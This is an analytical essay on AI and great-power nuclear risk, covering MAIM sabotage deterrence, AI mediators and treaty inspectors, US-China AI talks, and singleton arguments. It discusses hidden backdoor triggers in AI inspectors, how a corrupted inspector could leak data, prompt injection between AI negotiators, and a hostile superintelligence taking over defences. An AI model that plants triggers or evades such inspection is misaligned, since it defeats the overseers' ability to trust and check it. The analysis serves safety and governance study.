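Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of attacks on AI projects to keep the peace, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tries to gain a monopoly through superintelligence, its rivals disable the project. The rivals could start with spying and then secretly corrupt training runs. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres.

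The paper claims that the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are hard to protect. Burying a large data centre would add years of construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it. The paper therefore rejects a single American project to build superintelligence. China could see the site by satellite and would not wait to find out whether the project would succeed. To stop sabotage from turning into war, the paper proposes that rivals agree on what counts as escalation, put data centres far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

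In the example above, secret sabotage might be worth 90 to B, since it avoids most of the damage of war. B should then act once p exceeds 12.5%, rather than 50%. If A knows this, it has much less reason to start racing. But the lower threshold also means B will act on weaker evidence.

That evidence may be very poor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that each country could miss a decisive advance by the other, or mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it. MAIM requires a state to act before the dangerous event, based on a forecast of what a rival's training run might produce, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everybody can see. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

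Two proposals from RAND, an American research organisation, would reduce states' fear of coming second in the AI race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks on it, and weakening the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will stay ahead. A state that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack or to cut corners on safety.

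I would not rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) alone. It may deter the most reckless AI projects, but it gives nuclear-armed states an ongoing reason to attack each other.

 It would also delay whatever protection superintelligence could bring. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and they don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

### AI as the way out of nuclear danger

Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that the prudent course is to build superhuman AI quickly. They argue that humanity has survived since 1945 partly by luck, and that a nuclear war will eventually happen if the danger persists. Financial crises, climate change and political decay add to the danger, because each can lead to a war that turns nuclear. Trade, prosperity and democracy once seemed to be reducing it, but the return of autocratic rule in Russia and China showed how easily that progress can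 reverse. They think a superhuman AI could find political solutions that people can't, and would have no national loyalties.

The danger of nuclear war accumulates, but, as with Yudkowsky's million-year standard, that doesn't mean humanity must hurry. At 1% a year, the chance of nuclear war over ten years is just under 10%. If a war killed a quarter of humanity, the expected loss from a decade's delay would be about 2.4% of the world's population. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 2.4 percentage points, and McAleese's guess about alignment research implies a cut of ten points. Ord's figure implies that the delay would add about a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction from nuclear war.

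These calculations overstate the case for haste because they assume that AI ends the nuclear danger as soon as it arrives. The claim about loyalty is even weaker, because it holds only if the AI pursues the good of humanity rather than obeying a government, and if hostile states believe that it does.

Supporters of building AI quickly also cite the apparent absence of alien civilisations. They argue that an AI that destroyed its makers could still spread through the galaxy, so this absence suggests that nuclear war destroys civilisations more often than AI does. But we would also see no aliens if civilisations were very rare, so their absence is weak evidence about either danger.

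### Which control structures reduce nuclear risk

| Control structure | Nuclear risk on the way | Nuclear risk once settled |
|---|---|---|
| One state races ahead and dominates | High, because rivals have reason to attack before the lead is final | Very low while the dominance lasts |
| Rivals who can disarm each other | High, as each fears that the other will get there first | High, because striking first pays |
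| Rivals with secure second-strike forces | Moderate, from arms racing and false alarms | Near today's level, or lower with better warning |
| A coalition that includes the main rivals | Low if they join before anyone has a decisive lead | Low while the agreement holds |

A company with a decisive lead belongs in the top row because foreign governments would probably treat it as an arm of the state where it operates. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also concludes that a race to superintelligence would raise the risk of great-power conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*.

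Dominance by one state probably gives the lowest nuclear risk in the end, but pursuing it may raise the cumulative chance of war for a long time. Suppose a bid for dominance brings a 5% yearly risk of nuclear war for five years and 0.01% afterwards, while rivals with secure forces face 1.5% for five years and 0.5% afterwards. The chance of war in the first five years is 23% with the bid for dominance and 7% with the rivals. The cumulative chance stays higher with the bid for about 37 more years. If the rivals use the first ten of those years to negotiate their yearly risk down to 0.1%, it stays higher for more than 150.

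## Agreements between rival powers that AI could help make and enforce

Rivals can reduce their yearly risk of war through an agreement only if each expects the other to keep it. Four obstacles often prevent such agreements. Each side hides the worst terms it would accept. Neither can bind its future leaders, and neither can check the other's compliance without asking to see military secrets. They may also disagree about what will happen without an agreement, so that only one of them sees a danger worth making concessions to avoid.

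AI could help with each obstacle, as a mediator, an enforcer, an inspector or a forecaster. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends building such tools early. It argues that a lead of a few months could matter when AI is improving quickly, and that developers can often build a helpful tool without anyone else's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require consensus. But a tool for making or enforcing a treaty is useful only once both sides trust it.

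Aligning an AI to obey its legitimate controllers is not enough when it helps rival powers make or enforce an agreement, because the signatories want different things. An AI mediator or inspector that faithfully serves one government is working against the other. Every signatory must be able to check that the system follows the agreement.

### Finding terms both sides would accept

Suppose two states want to cap the number of missiles each may keep. State A would accept any cap of at least 100, and state B any cap up to 160. Neither will reveal its limit, because the other would then hold out for that number. An AI mediator could hear both limits in confidence and propose the midpoint of 130. Unlike a human diplomat, it could then erase what it had heard.

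Confidentiality doesn't make the parties honest, though. If A claims to need 140, the midpoint rises to 150. If B also exaggerates, claiming it can't go above 120, the mediator finds no overlap, and the talks fail even though both states would have accepted 130. Economists have proved that in many bargaining problems of this kind, no mediator can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

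If the mediator secretly serves A, A learns that B would go to 160 and holds out for it. The better the mediator is aligned with A, the worse this is for B. B should therefore tell nothing to a mediator it can't check, so A gains little from offering one.

The best-known experiment on AI mediation involved an easier task. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published results for a system called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups, typically of five, wrote down their views on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted statements the group might endorse, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts and showed the group the winner. The members then wrote criticisms, and the system revised the statement.

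The experiments had 5,734 participants in all. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the human mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that AI can outperform a skilled diplomat. The participants also had little reason to lie, and they lost nothing by agreeing. A government that accepts a missile cap gives up weapons, and may have to defend the deal to generals who would rather keep them.

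A negotiation contest that MIT researchers reported in 2025 resembled real bargaining more closely. Entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. Warm negotiators tended to do well, but so did some that used "prompt injection", text that tricks another model into following new instructions. Intelligence agencies would attack an AI mediator far more skilfully than the entrants did, and today's language models are not secure enough to hold a state's bargaining secrets.

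### Agreeing on what will happen without a deal

Suppose two states, A and B, are considering a pause in AI development. Each values its present position at 100 and expects to gain 10 by racing ahead, unless the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing. If the risk of catastrophe is x, racing is worth 110(1 − x), so a state should prefer the pause if x is above about 9%. If A puts the risk at 5% and B at 30%, A will refuse to sign. If both believed a forecast of 15%, both would sign.

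Forethought suggests that AI forecasters with strong track records could bring rivals' expectations closer together. But a good record on elections and oil prices is weak evidence that a forecaster would be right about the first superintelligence, which has no precedent. A government could also train a forecaster to be accurate about everything except the questions it wants to mislead its rival about. Both states would therefore need to examine the system, and would probably compare its forecasts with their own forecasters' predictions.

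Better forecasts can also prevent agreement. Two states that each see an even chance of winning a race may both prefer a truce. If a forecaster convinces them that one of them will win, that state loses much of its reason to sign a truce.

### An AI inspector for a missile treaty

A human inspector who counts missiles at a factory may also see how they work, and will remember it. Forethought proposes AI inspectors that governments could trust not to leak such secrets.

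To see what that trust would require, suppose A and B agree to keep no more than 300 missiles each and to build them only at declared factories. An AI inspector at each factory gate watches the lorries through cameras and scanners. Each month it sends both governments one of three answers: within the limit, over the limit, or unable to tell.

The short answers protect the factory's secrets. Twelve monthly reports with three possible answers each allow 3¹², or about 530,000, different sequences. Even a corrupted inspector could therefore leak only about 19 bits of information a year, too little to convey a missile design. The inspector would have to report at fixed times, because the timing could also carry a message, and the box would have to be free of hidden transmitters.

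Governments A and B would have to build the AI inspectors for B's factories together, because B would suspect inspectors built by A of spying, and A would suspect inspectors built by B of always reporting compliance. They would need to write the specification jointly, train the system on data both had examined, and each keep a full copy. They could test the system by staging violations. Both could then use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, to confirm that the installed version was the one they had tested.

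The governments would also have to check the hardware. Suppose a joint workshop makes 20 identical boxes. The governments take apart ten at random and install one of the other ten, also chosen at random. Someone who tampers with one box has a 50% chance of being caught and only a 5% chance that the governments install that box. Tampering with five boxes raises the chance of being caught to 98%.

Hidden triggers in the software are harder to find. A programmer might secretly train the inspector to ignore any lorry with a certain pattern on its side. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that some triggers are easy for a system to recognise but practically impossible for testers to produce, such as the factors of a very large number. They suggest supervising a system closely whenever it meets an unfamiliar input, and using tools that interpret its internal computations.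 They think developers willing to pay heavily could probably build sufficiently transparent systems eventually. Counting missiles needs only a narrow system, which should be easier to examine than a general one.

These tests work best when the testers are about as capable as the people and systems they are checking. If A's AI is far ahead of B's, B can't rule out tricks it is unable to imagine. So rivals will find it easiest to build a shared inspector while their abilities are close.

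The treaty needs a procedure for disputes because even honest inspectors make mistakes. If they examine 10,000 lorries a year and wrongly flag one in a thousand, they raise ten false alarms. If one lorry does carry an illegal missile, and the inspectors have a 90% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in twelve is genuine.

Suppose the inspector reports that A is over the limit, and A replies that the extra object was a training dummy. Officials from both sides first play the sealed recording to fresh copies of the inspector, inside the factory so that the pictures never leave it. They present the evidence in several orders to check whether the order changes the answer, a precaution Finnveden and colleagues recommend for important decisions. If the finding stands, A has two weeks to show the object to a small joint team. If A refuses, the object counts as a missile under the treaty,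 and B may build one more.

A can still reject the finding, since no court has power over two nuclear states. But its denial will be less convincing if A helped build the inspector and its own copy of the inspector reaches the same finding. The gate inspectors would also miss a secret factory, so both sides would still need satellites and spies.

### Making promises binding

Detecting a violation deters a state only if a penalty follows. In the example in which state A developed a powerful AI, dominating B was worth 150 to A and sharing power was worth 120. A penalty of more than 30 would make sharing the better choice for A if the penalty were certain. If the penalty is 60, A will keep its promise to share only if it thinks the chance of being penalized is above 50%.

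Automatic enforcement could raise that chance. Both states might deposit money that a jointly tested system would release to the victim of a violation, or use computer chips that run only with both governments' permission. Forethought thinks sufficiently robust AI could enforce some treaty provisions itself. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that governments with different values could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between them, then give those systems the military power to enforce it, so that no later leader could break the agreement simply by changing their mind.

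Shared trust matters most here, because an enforcer that secretly obeyed A would punish only B. An institution able to overrule every state would also be what Bostrom calls a singleton, even if its members had created it by treaty. Mistakes would matter more too, since with ten false alarms a year, an enforcer that retaliated at once could start the war it was meant to prevent. Allowing the other side to build a matching missile is a safer automatic penalty, because the governments can reverse it.

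Forethought also warns about tools that make commitments more credible. With such tools, states might race to extort one another with threats they could not withdraw, or lock in important choices before they understood them well enough.

### How long an agreement could last

In the earlier four-outcome example, the well-coordinated world had a hazard of 0.001% a year and an expected survival of 100,000 years. Suppose its agreement also had a 0.1% chance each year of collapsing into permanent rivalry, where the hazard is 0.1% a year. Expected survival would fall to about 2,000 years. Most of the long-run benefit of coordination therefore depends on how long the agreement lasts.

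Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could enable an institution to pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They use "AGI" to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. One of their examples is a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. They claim that such lasting institutions would be feasible, not that they are likely.

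The argument starts with preserving the institution's goals. Later generations have to guess what the writers of an old text meant. An institution could store an AI that had discussed the goals at length with the institution's founders, and restart it whenever a hard case arose. Computers can also correct copying errors by comparing several copies. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. Keeping copies in many places would protect against local disasters.

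The institution then needs AI that carries out the goals loyally. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than alignment in general, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could ban faster but less reliable competitors. The institution could guard against gradual changes in its systems' goals by resetting them often and having unchanged versions supervise those that had learned more.

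Finally, outsiders may be too weak to overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume it begins with uncontested military and economic power. It could then run far more loyal AI systems than there are people, and watch anyone who might threaten it. They estimated that computing power similar to or greater than that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022.

They consider the arguments about preserving information and resisting outsiders solid, but are less certain about loyalty. A majority vote among copies removes random errors, but if the same experience changes every copy's goals in the same way, the vote will confirm the change. The meaning of a goal can also become unclear as the world changes. An AI enforcing a ban on "missiles" would have to decide what to do about a weapon nobody had thought of when the states signed.

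Finnveden and colleagues reply that a cautious enough institution could avoid troubling ideas, or even halt philosophical and technological progress. That might keep the institution stable, but few states would knowingly agree to such an arrangement. They also leave open whether a cyberattack could bring down a world with such centralised power.

The argument assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have already agreed to create the institution. According to the argument, coordinating them would probably be a bigger obstacle than cost. One suggested alternative is for the institution to secure itself for a few decades at first and extend that period later. It could also remain open to chosen sources of change, such as a vote. A treaty that its signatories could amend by unanimous agreement would be less likely to preserve a bad rule forever.

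### What the United States and China have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. After the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements. The White House version calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese version calls it "AI".

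A channel for the US and China to report AI incidents to each other requires much less trust than inspections, because each government decides what to report. But the two countries would still have to set up the institutions it needs. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need technical staff and an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

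Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. He argues that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the narrow gap would help both countries check a shared inspector, but it also makes them less willing to accept limits.

Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out broader aims for the dialogue. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, these included sharing the best ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, as well as preventing misunderstandings. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on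 its own.

This would go further than Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

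TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because satellite photos of a missile launcher can't show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it automatically. An inspector would need access to command records, which a military would be very reluctant to show a rival.

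Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would begin. The two leaders may discuss the guardrails in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

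## Whether lasting protection requires a single dominant power

The longest-lasting agreements that Finnveden and colleagues describe depend on an institution that no state can defy. Some writers go further and suggest that humanity will be permanently safe only under a single power, probably one with superintelligence. Whether they are right depends on how low the risk must be and which dangers people can guard against without such a power.

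### How far the risk has to fall

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad models the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils". In his model, humanity faces a high risk of extinction, r, in each of the next N centuries. If it survives them, the risk drops to a much lower level, s, and stays there. Each century it survives has the same value, v.

Suppose people today can cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The benefit is

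fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V,

where V is the value of a world that has reached safety, equal to v(1 − s)/s. The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds the value of one century. Any large benefit has to come from the part after it, which multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones and by the value of the safe future. If the later risk is 1% a century, that future is worth 99 centuries. If it is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

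Thorstad sets r at 20% and calculates the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. His results, in centuries of present value, are:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

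(His text values the cut at 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, but his formula agrees with the 16 in his table.) If the risk stays at 20% forever, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity can expect to last only about four more centuries. He concludes that people who think the present risk is very high can consider reducing it astronomically important only if the danger will be short and the later risk tiny.

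The model also implies that, if AI ends the danger, the level of risk afterward matters more than how soon the danger ends. If the danger ends after one century and the later risk is 0.1%, the expected future is worth about 800 centuries. Ending the danger a century later reduces this to about 640, but a later risk of 1% instead of 0.1% reduces it to only about 80. By this measure, humanity should be willing to accept ten extra centuries at 20% risk to reach a world ten times safer, even though it would have less than a one in ten chance of surviving that long. Hardly anyone who cares about people now alive would accept that trade.

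A later risk of 0.1% a century is about 0.001% a year, the same as the risk in the well-coordinated world of the earlier four-outcome example. Reaching that level from 20% a century requires a 200-fold reduction. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, wealth or space settlement will achieve this soon. He sets aside the argument that AI could achieve it by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, because that argument raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper.

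His later criticism of the singularity hypothesis bears indirectly on that argument. The hypothesis, which he criticised in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Jacob Haimes, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, holds that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. If he is right, rivals will have more time to catch up, and one project is less likely to leap ahead and dominate the world. But a single power could also arise slowly, by conquest or by treaty, and his criticism doesn't show how safe the world would be under such a power.

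### Whether unity is enough

Thorstad considers whether humanity could become safer by becoming more united. A government that cares only about its own citizens, who are 5% of the world's people, ignores 95% of the harm from extinction. A world government would count twenty times as many people, so preventing extinction would matter at most twenty times as much to it. For China and India, which each have more than 15% of the world's people, the factor is less than seven. He thinks these increases are far too small to produce the fall in risk that the model needs.

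His argument is about how much a government would care about the risk, but unity also changes the risk itself. If two nuclear powers merged, neither would have to fear the other's missiles, even if their new government never considered extinction. Ending rivalry could therefore cut the risk of war by much more than a factor of twenty. It would reduce the risk from an engineered virus less, because that risk depends on how much effort the government makes. Thorstad also doubts that governments will become patient enough to make great sacrifices for people in the distant future, since voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

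A more hopeful argument relies on wealth. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner models a society that divides its workers between producing consumption goods, C, and producing safety, H. Existential risk is proportional to

CᵋH⁻ᵝ,

so it rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should move workers and research into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that, under a range of conditions, the best policy eventually drives the risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting for billions of years.

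Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a short time of perils, but objects that the greatest dangers come from new technology rather than consumption. He adds that safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could push them towards it. Countries also may not adopt the best policy, because safety is a global public good. A country that pays for it receives only part of the benefit and would prefer others to pay.

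A single power could solve this last problem, but so could a small coalition if the benefit is much larger than the cost. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and is worth $1 trillion to the world. A country that receives 5% of the benefit gains $50 billion, so it won't pay for the measure alone. A world government would pay for it, and so would three such countries acting together, since they would gain $150 billion between them.

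### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom favours a singleton, provided it is a good one, because a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve certain fundamental coordination problems. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he described how AI could produce one if the first project to build a superintelligence gained a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. He also considered a world in which several projects succeed at about the same time and later unite by treaty, though he expected them to have trouble agreeing on terms and checking compliance.

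The same book claims that a singleton that was patient, understood existential risks and faced no intelligent opponent could survive and eventually settle much of the reachable universe, even if it started with fairly modest technology. It could take its time because it would have no rivals. The claim depends heavily on the patience and good judgement of this "wise" singleton, but Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires neither quality.

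His fullest argument is in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis, as quoted in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes that almost everybody condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary enough that at least a few people would destroy civilisation if they could.

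To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines a different history of nuclear weapons. Building one requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only large and expensive facilities can produce them. But before physicists understood the reaction, nobody could have been sure that it would be so difficult. If a piece of metal, some glass and a battery had been enough, anyone could have destroyed a city. Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which technology could make the world vulnerable:

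| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A weapon is so destructive and easy to make that some individual or small group uses it | Nuclear weapons made from household materials | Very effective policing everywhere |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors are able to cause devastation and have an incentive to do so | Nuclear forces that favour whoever strikes first | Global governance |
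| Type 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Global warming much worse than the real kind | Global governance |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people set it off by accident | An experiment that starts an unforeseen chain reaction | Great caution about new technology |

The policing would have to stop almost every attack before it happened. Bostrom imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim it is true.

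Even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, extinction may not follow. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* notes that Bostrom counts as devastation either the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. Preventing that many deaths would justify a great deal. But most of humanity would survive, so the chance of a black ball is not an estimate of existential risk.

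### Covering every country without one ruler

Easily made weapons are the best reason to want some form of central control. Suppose an invention lets any one of a million people destroy civilisation, and each of them has a one in ten million chance of trying in any given year, so the chance that somebody tries is about 10% a year. To reduce the yearly risk to 0.001%, the police would have to stop 9,999 out of every 10,000 attempts.

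Now suppose these people are spread evenly across a hundred countries. The police stop every attempt in 99 of them and none in the other. The yearly risk is then 0.1%, a hundred times the target. A single country that can't or won't police the weapon therefore leaves everyone else in danger.

So the policing has to cover every country, but one government doesn't have to do it all. Separate national police forces would be enough if some arrangement could make the last holdout take part. The major powers might jointly threaten to cut off the holdout's trade, or they might sign a treaty that lets inspectors enter any country.

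A treaty organisation that no state could defy would still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. So even if he is right that such weapons call for a singleton, it doesn't follow that one country should dominate the rest. Many states could share control of the organisation, choose its officials and limit its powers to a few weapons. Such an organisation would be hard to create, but it would also be hard for one country to dominate the world.

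Very intrusive policing might also provoke some of the attacks it is meant to prevent. If surveillance made people three times as likely to attempt an attack, the police could let through only one attempt in 30,000, rather than one in 10,000, to achieve the same safety. AI could watch more people than human officers could, but the system would need an extremely low false alarm rate. A rate of 0.001% across eight billion people would produce 80,000 false alarms every day.

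### What a singleton removes and what it leaves

A single dominant power would end war between great powers, arms races, and races to build dangerous AI, because it would have no rivals. It could stop a risky line of research without worrying that someone else would continue it, which would help protect against both weapons and accidents with new technology. It could also make everyone contribute to safety.

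A single dominant power does not automatically protect anyone from earthquakes, asteroids or disease. Such a power, if it is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, can defeat any threat to itself, but some threats to humanity do not threaten the singleton. For example, an AI that ran the world without needing people could survive a plague that killed them all.

A singleton also brings its own dangers. It could be a tyranny, or it might split into factions that fight a civil war with the weapons it had collected. It might misjudge a new technology, with no independent government able to refuse to use it. If it relied on AI, one hidden fault in the AI could affect every country at once, and nobody outside could resist.

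These dangers limit how safe a singleton can make the world. Suppose rivals who have already built good defences face a 1% risk of extinction each century, and a singleton would remove nine-tenths of that risk. Suppose too that the singleton has a 2% chance each century of falling into civil war, and that one such war in ten would end humanity. Its total risk is then 0.3% a century, with 0.1% from the old dangers and 0.2% from civil war. The expected future is about 330 centuries, compared with about 100 among the rivals and 1,000 under a singleton that never broke up. Most of the remaining danger would come from the singleton itself, so making it better at suppressing outside threats would have limited benefit.

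### Safety from many sources

EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes a list by Carl Shulman, the researcher who proposed making the world immune to pandemics. He thinks it quite likely that, if civilisation survives, existential risk will approach zero within a few centuries. He gives seven reasons, only some of which need central enforcement:

| Shulman's reason for expecting safety | Does it need central enforcement? |
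|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | No, countries can prepare separately |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop biological threats | No, though poor countries would need help to pay |
| Advanced technology protects neutral countries from nuclear winter | No, neutral countries can store or grow their own food |
| Local production lets economies recover after a disruption | No |
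| Space colonies survive disasters elsewhere | No, unless the colonies threaten one another |
| Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI | Only if a single misaligned AI could win before others stopped it |
| AI police enforce stable policies, such as a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction | Yes, everywhere the ban applies |

Most of these protections could therefore develop in a world with many independent powers, though some would protect people better than others. Preparing neutral countries for nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight that crops need, would help humanity survive a war but would not protect the cities under attack.

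Some of the protections also work against each other. If every town could make whatever it needed, society would recover quickly from a disaster, but people could also make weapons without buying anything that a government could track. That would make the ban at the bottom of the table harder to enforce.

Space colonies are unlikely to help soon. Thorstad points out that they mainly protect against natural disasters, which account for a tiny part of the one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe that Toby Ord estimates for the next century. Terrorists or a hostile AI able to kill everyone on Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars too. Distance would give real protection once people had settled many star systems, but that would take many millennia.

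Settlement of that kind would also limit central control. The nearest star system is more than four light-years away, so a government on Earth would wait more than eight years for an answer to any order. To police every colony, a singleton would have to send loyal enforcers, probably AI systems, with each group of settlers.

Shulman's list ends with the idea that the world will keep changing until it reaches some stable situation. Suppose that each century there is a 10% chance of settling into a safe and stable state and a 20% chance of extinction. Humanity's chance of eventually reaching safety is then about 33%. If the risk of extinction is only 2% per century, that chance rises to about 83%. However, a stable situation can also be a bad one. If there is also a 10% chance each century of settling permanently into an oppressive regime, the chance of reaching the good state falls from about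 83% to about 45%.

### Why a moderate chance of safety matters

Shulman also disputes strong pessimism about reaching lasting safety, arguing that humanity's expected future would be short only if it were nearly certain that no safe and stable state is attainable. Even a 50% chance of reaching such a state makes the expected future very long, because the safest outcomes contribute most of the expected years.

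Thorstad's own figures support this. If this century and the next are dangerous and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If there is an even chance that the danger instead continues forever, the cut is worth about 80 centuries, and if the chance of reaching safety is 1%, it is worth about 1.7. But if the safe state would last a billion years on average, a 1% chance of reaching it makes the cut worth about 1,600 centuries.

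Thorstad replies that existential risk could fall for a while and then rise again, because people will keep inventing weapons and reckless leaders will keep coming to power. Suppose the normal risk is 0.01% a century, but each century has a 1% chance of starting a dangerous period that lasts two centuries, with a 20% risk in each. These periods add about 0.36 percentage points to the average risk per century, which cuts humanity's expected future from 10,000 centuries to about 270.

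This reply makes the case for a singleton seem stronger, since a permanent authority could try to stop new dangerous periods from starting. But some decentralised protections also last. An air filter in a wall keeps working when a reckless leader takes office, whereas a treaty may not. A new weapon might get past the filter, so people would have to keep improving their defences. Safety without a singleton therefore depends on whether defence can keep up with attack for a very long time.

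### The case for decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin thinks defence has a better chance than many forecasters allow. In his 2025 response to the AI 2027 scenario, he objects that in such scenarios the most powerful AI gains astonishing abilities while everyone else keeps roughly today's technology. If the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. He is therefore wary of plans that rely on one well-meaning power winning the race, and wants defensive technology to spread widely.

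His approach has practical advantages. A country can protect its own buildings and computers without persuading its rivals to do anything. Better filters threaten nobody, so a rival has no reason to attack before the filters are ready. And if one government turns out to be corrupt or incompetent, the others still have their defences.

The best reply is that a single attack that gets through may be enough to cause a catastrophe. An attacker can try many times and choose the weakest target, so defenders have to stop every attempt. This problem is more serious if the damage spreads beyond the place attacked.

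Suppose a disease can kill everyone in a region only if it gets past the region's defences, and each of 50 regions has a 10% chance of keeping it out. The chance that at least one region survives is 99.5%. Even weak defences can prevent extinction in this case, because an attacker has to succeed in every region.

Now suppose a weapon would ruin the whole atmosphere if anybody used it, and each of the 50 regions has a 99.9% chance of preventing its use within its own borders over a century. The chance that someone uses it somewhere is still almost 5%. Even a region that perfectly protects itself against its own citizens can be destroyed because another region fails to stop someone.

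The calculation for the disease is too optimistic if all the defences share a weakness. Every region might buy the same sensor or rely on copies of the same AI. If there were a 5% chance of a flaw that disabled all of the defences, the chance that at least one region survived would be at most 95%. Decentralised defence works best when the defenders use different equipment and software, even though it would be cheaper for everyone to buy the same system.

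A hostile superintelligence would be harder to defend against than a disease, because it could study the defences and attack the computers that run them. Buterin's comparison between the strongest and second-strongest AI assumes that they are fairly close in ability. If the gap is large, the weaker AI may install air filters in time but still lose control of them to the stronger one. Decentralised defence against AI therefore requires that nobody gets too far ahead. The usual route to a singleton depends on someone gaining such a lead, so a government can't fully pursue both strategies at once.

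### Which dangers need central control

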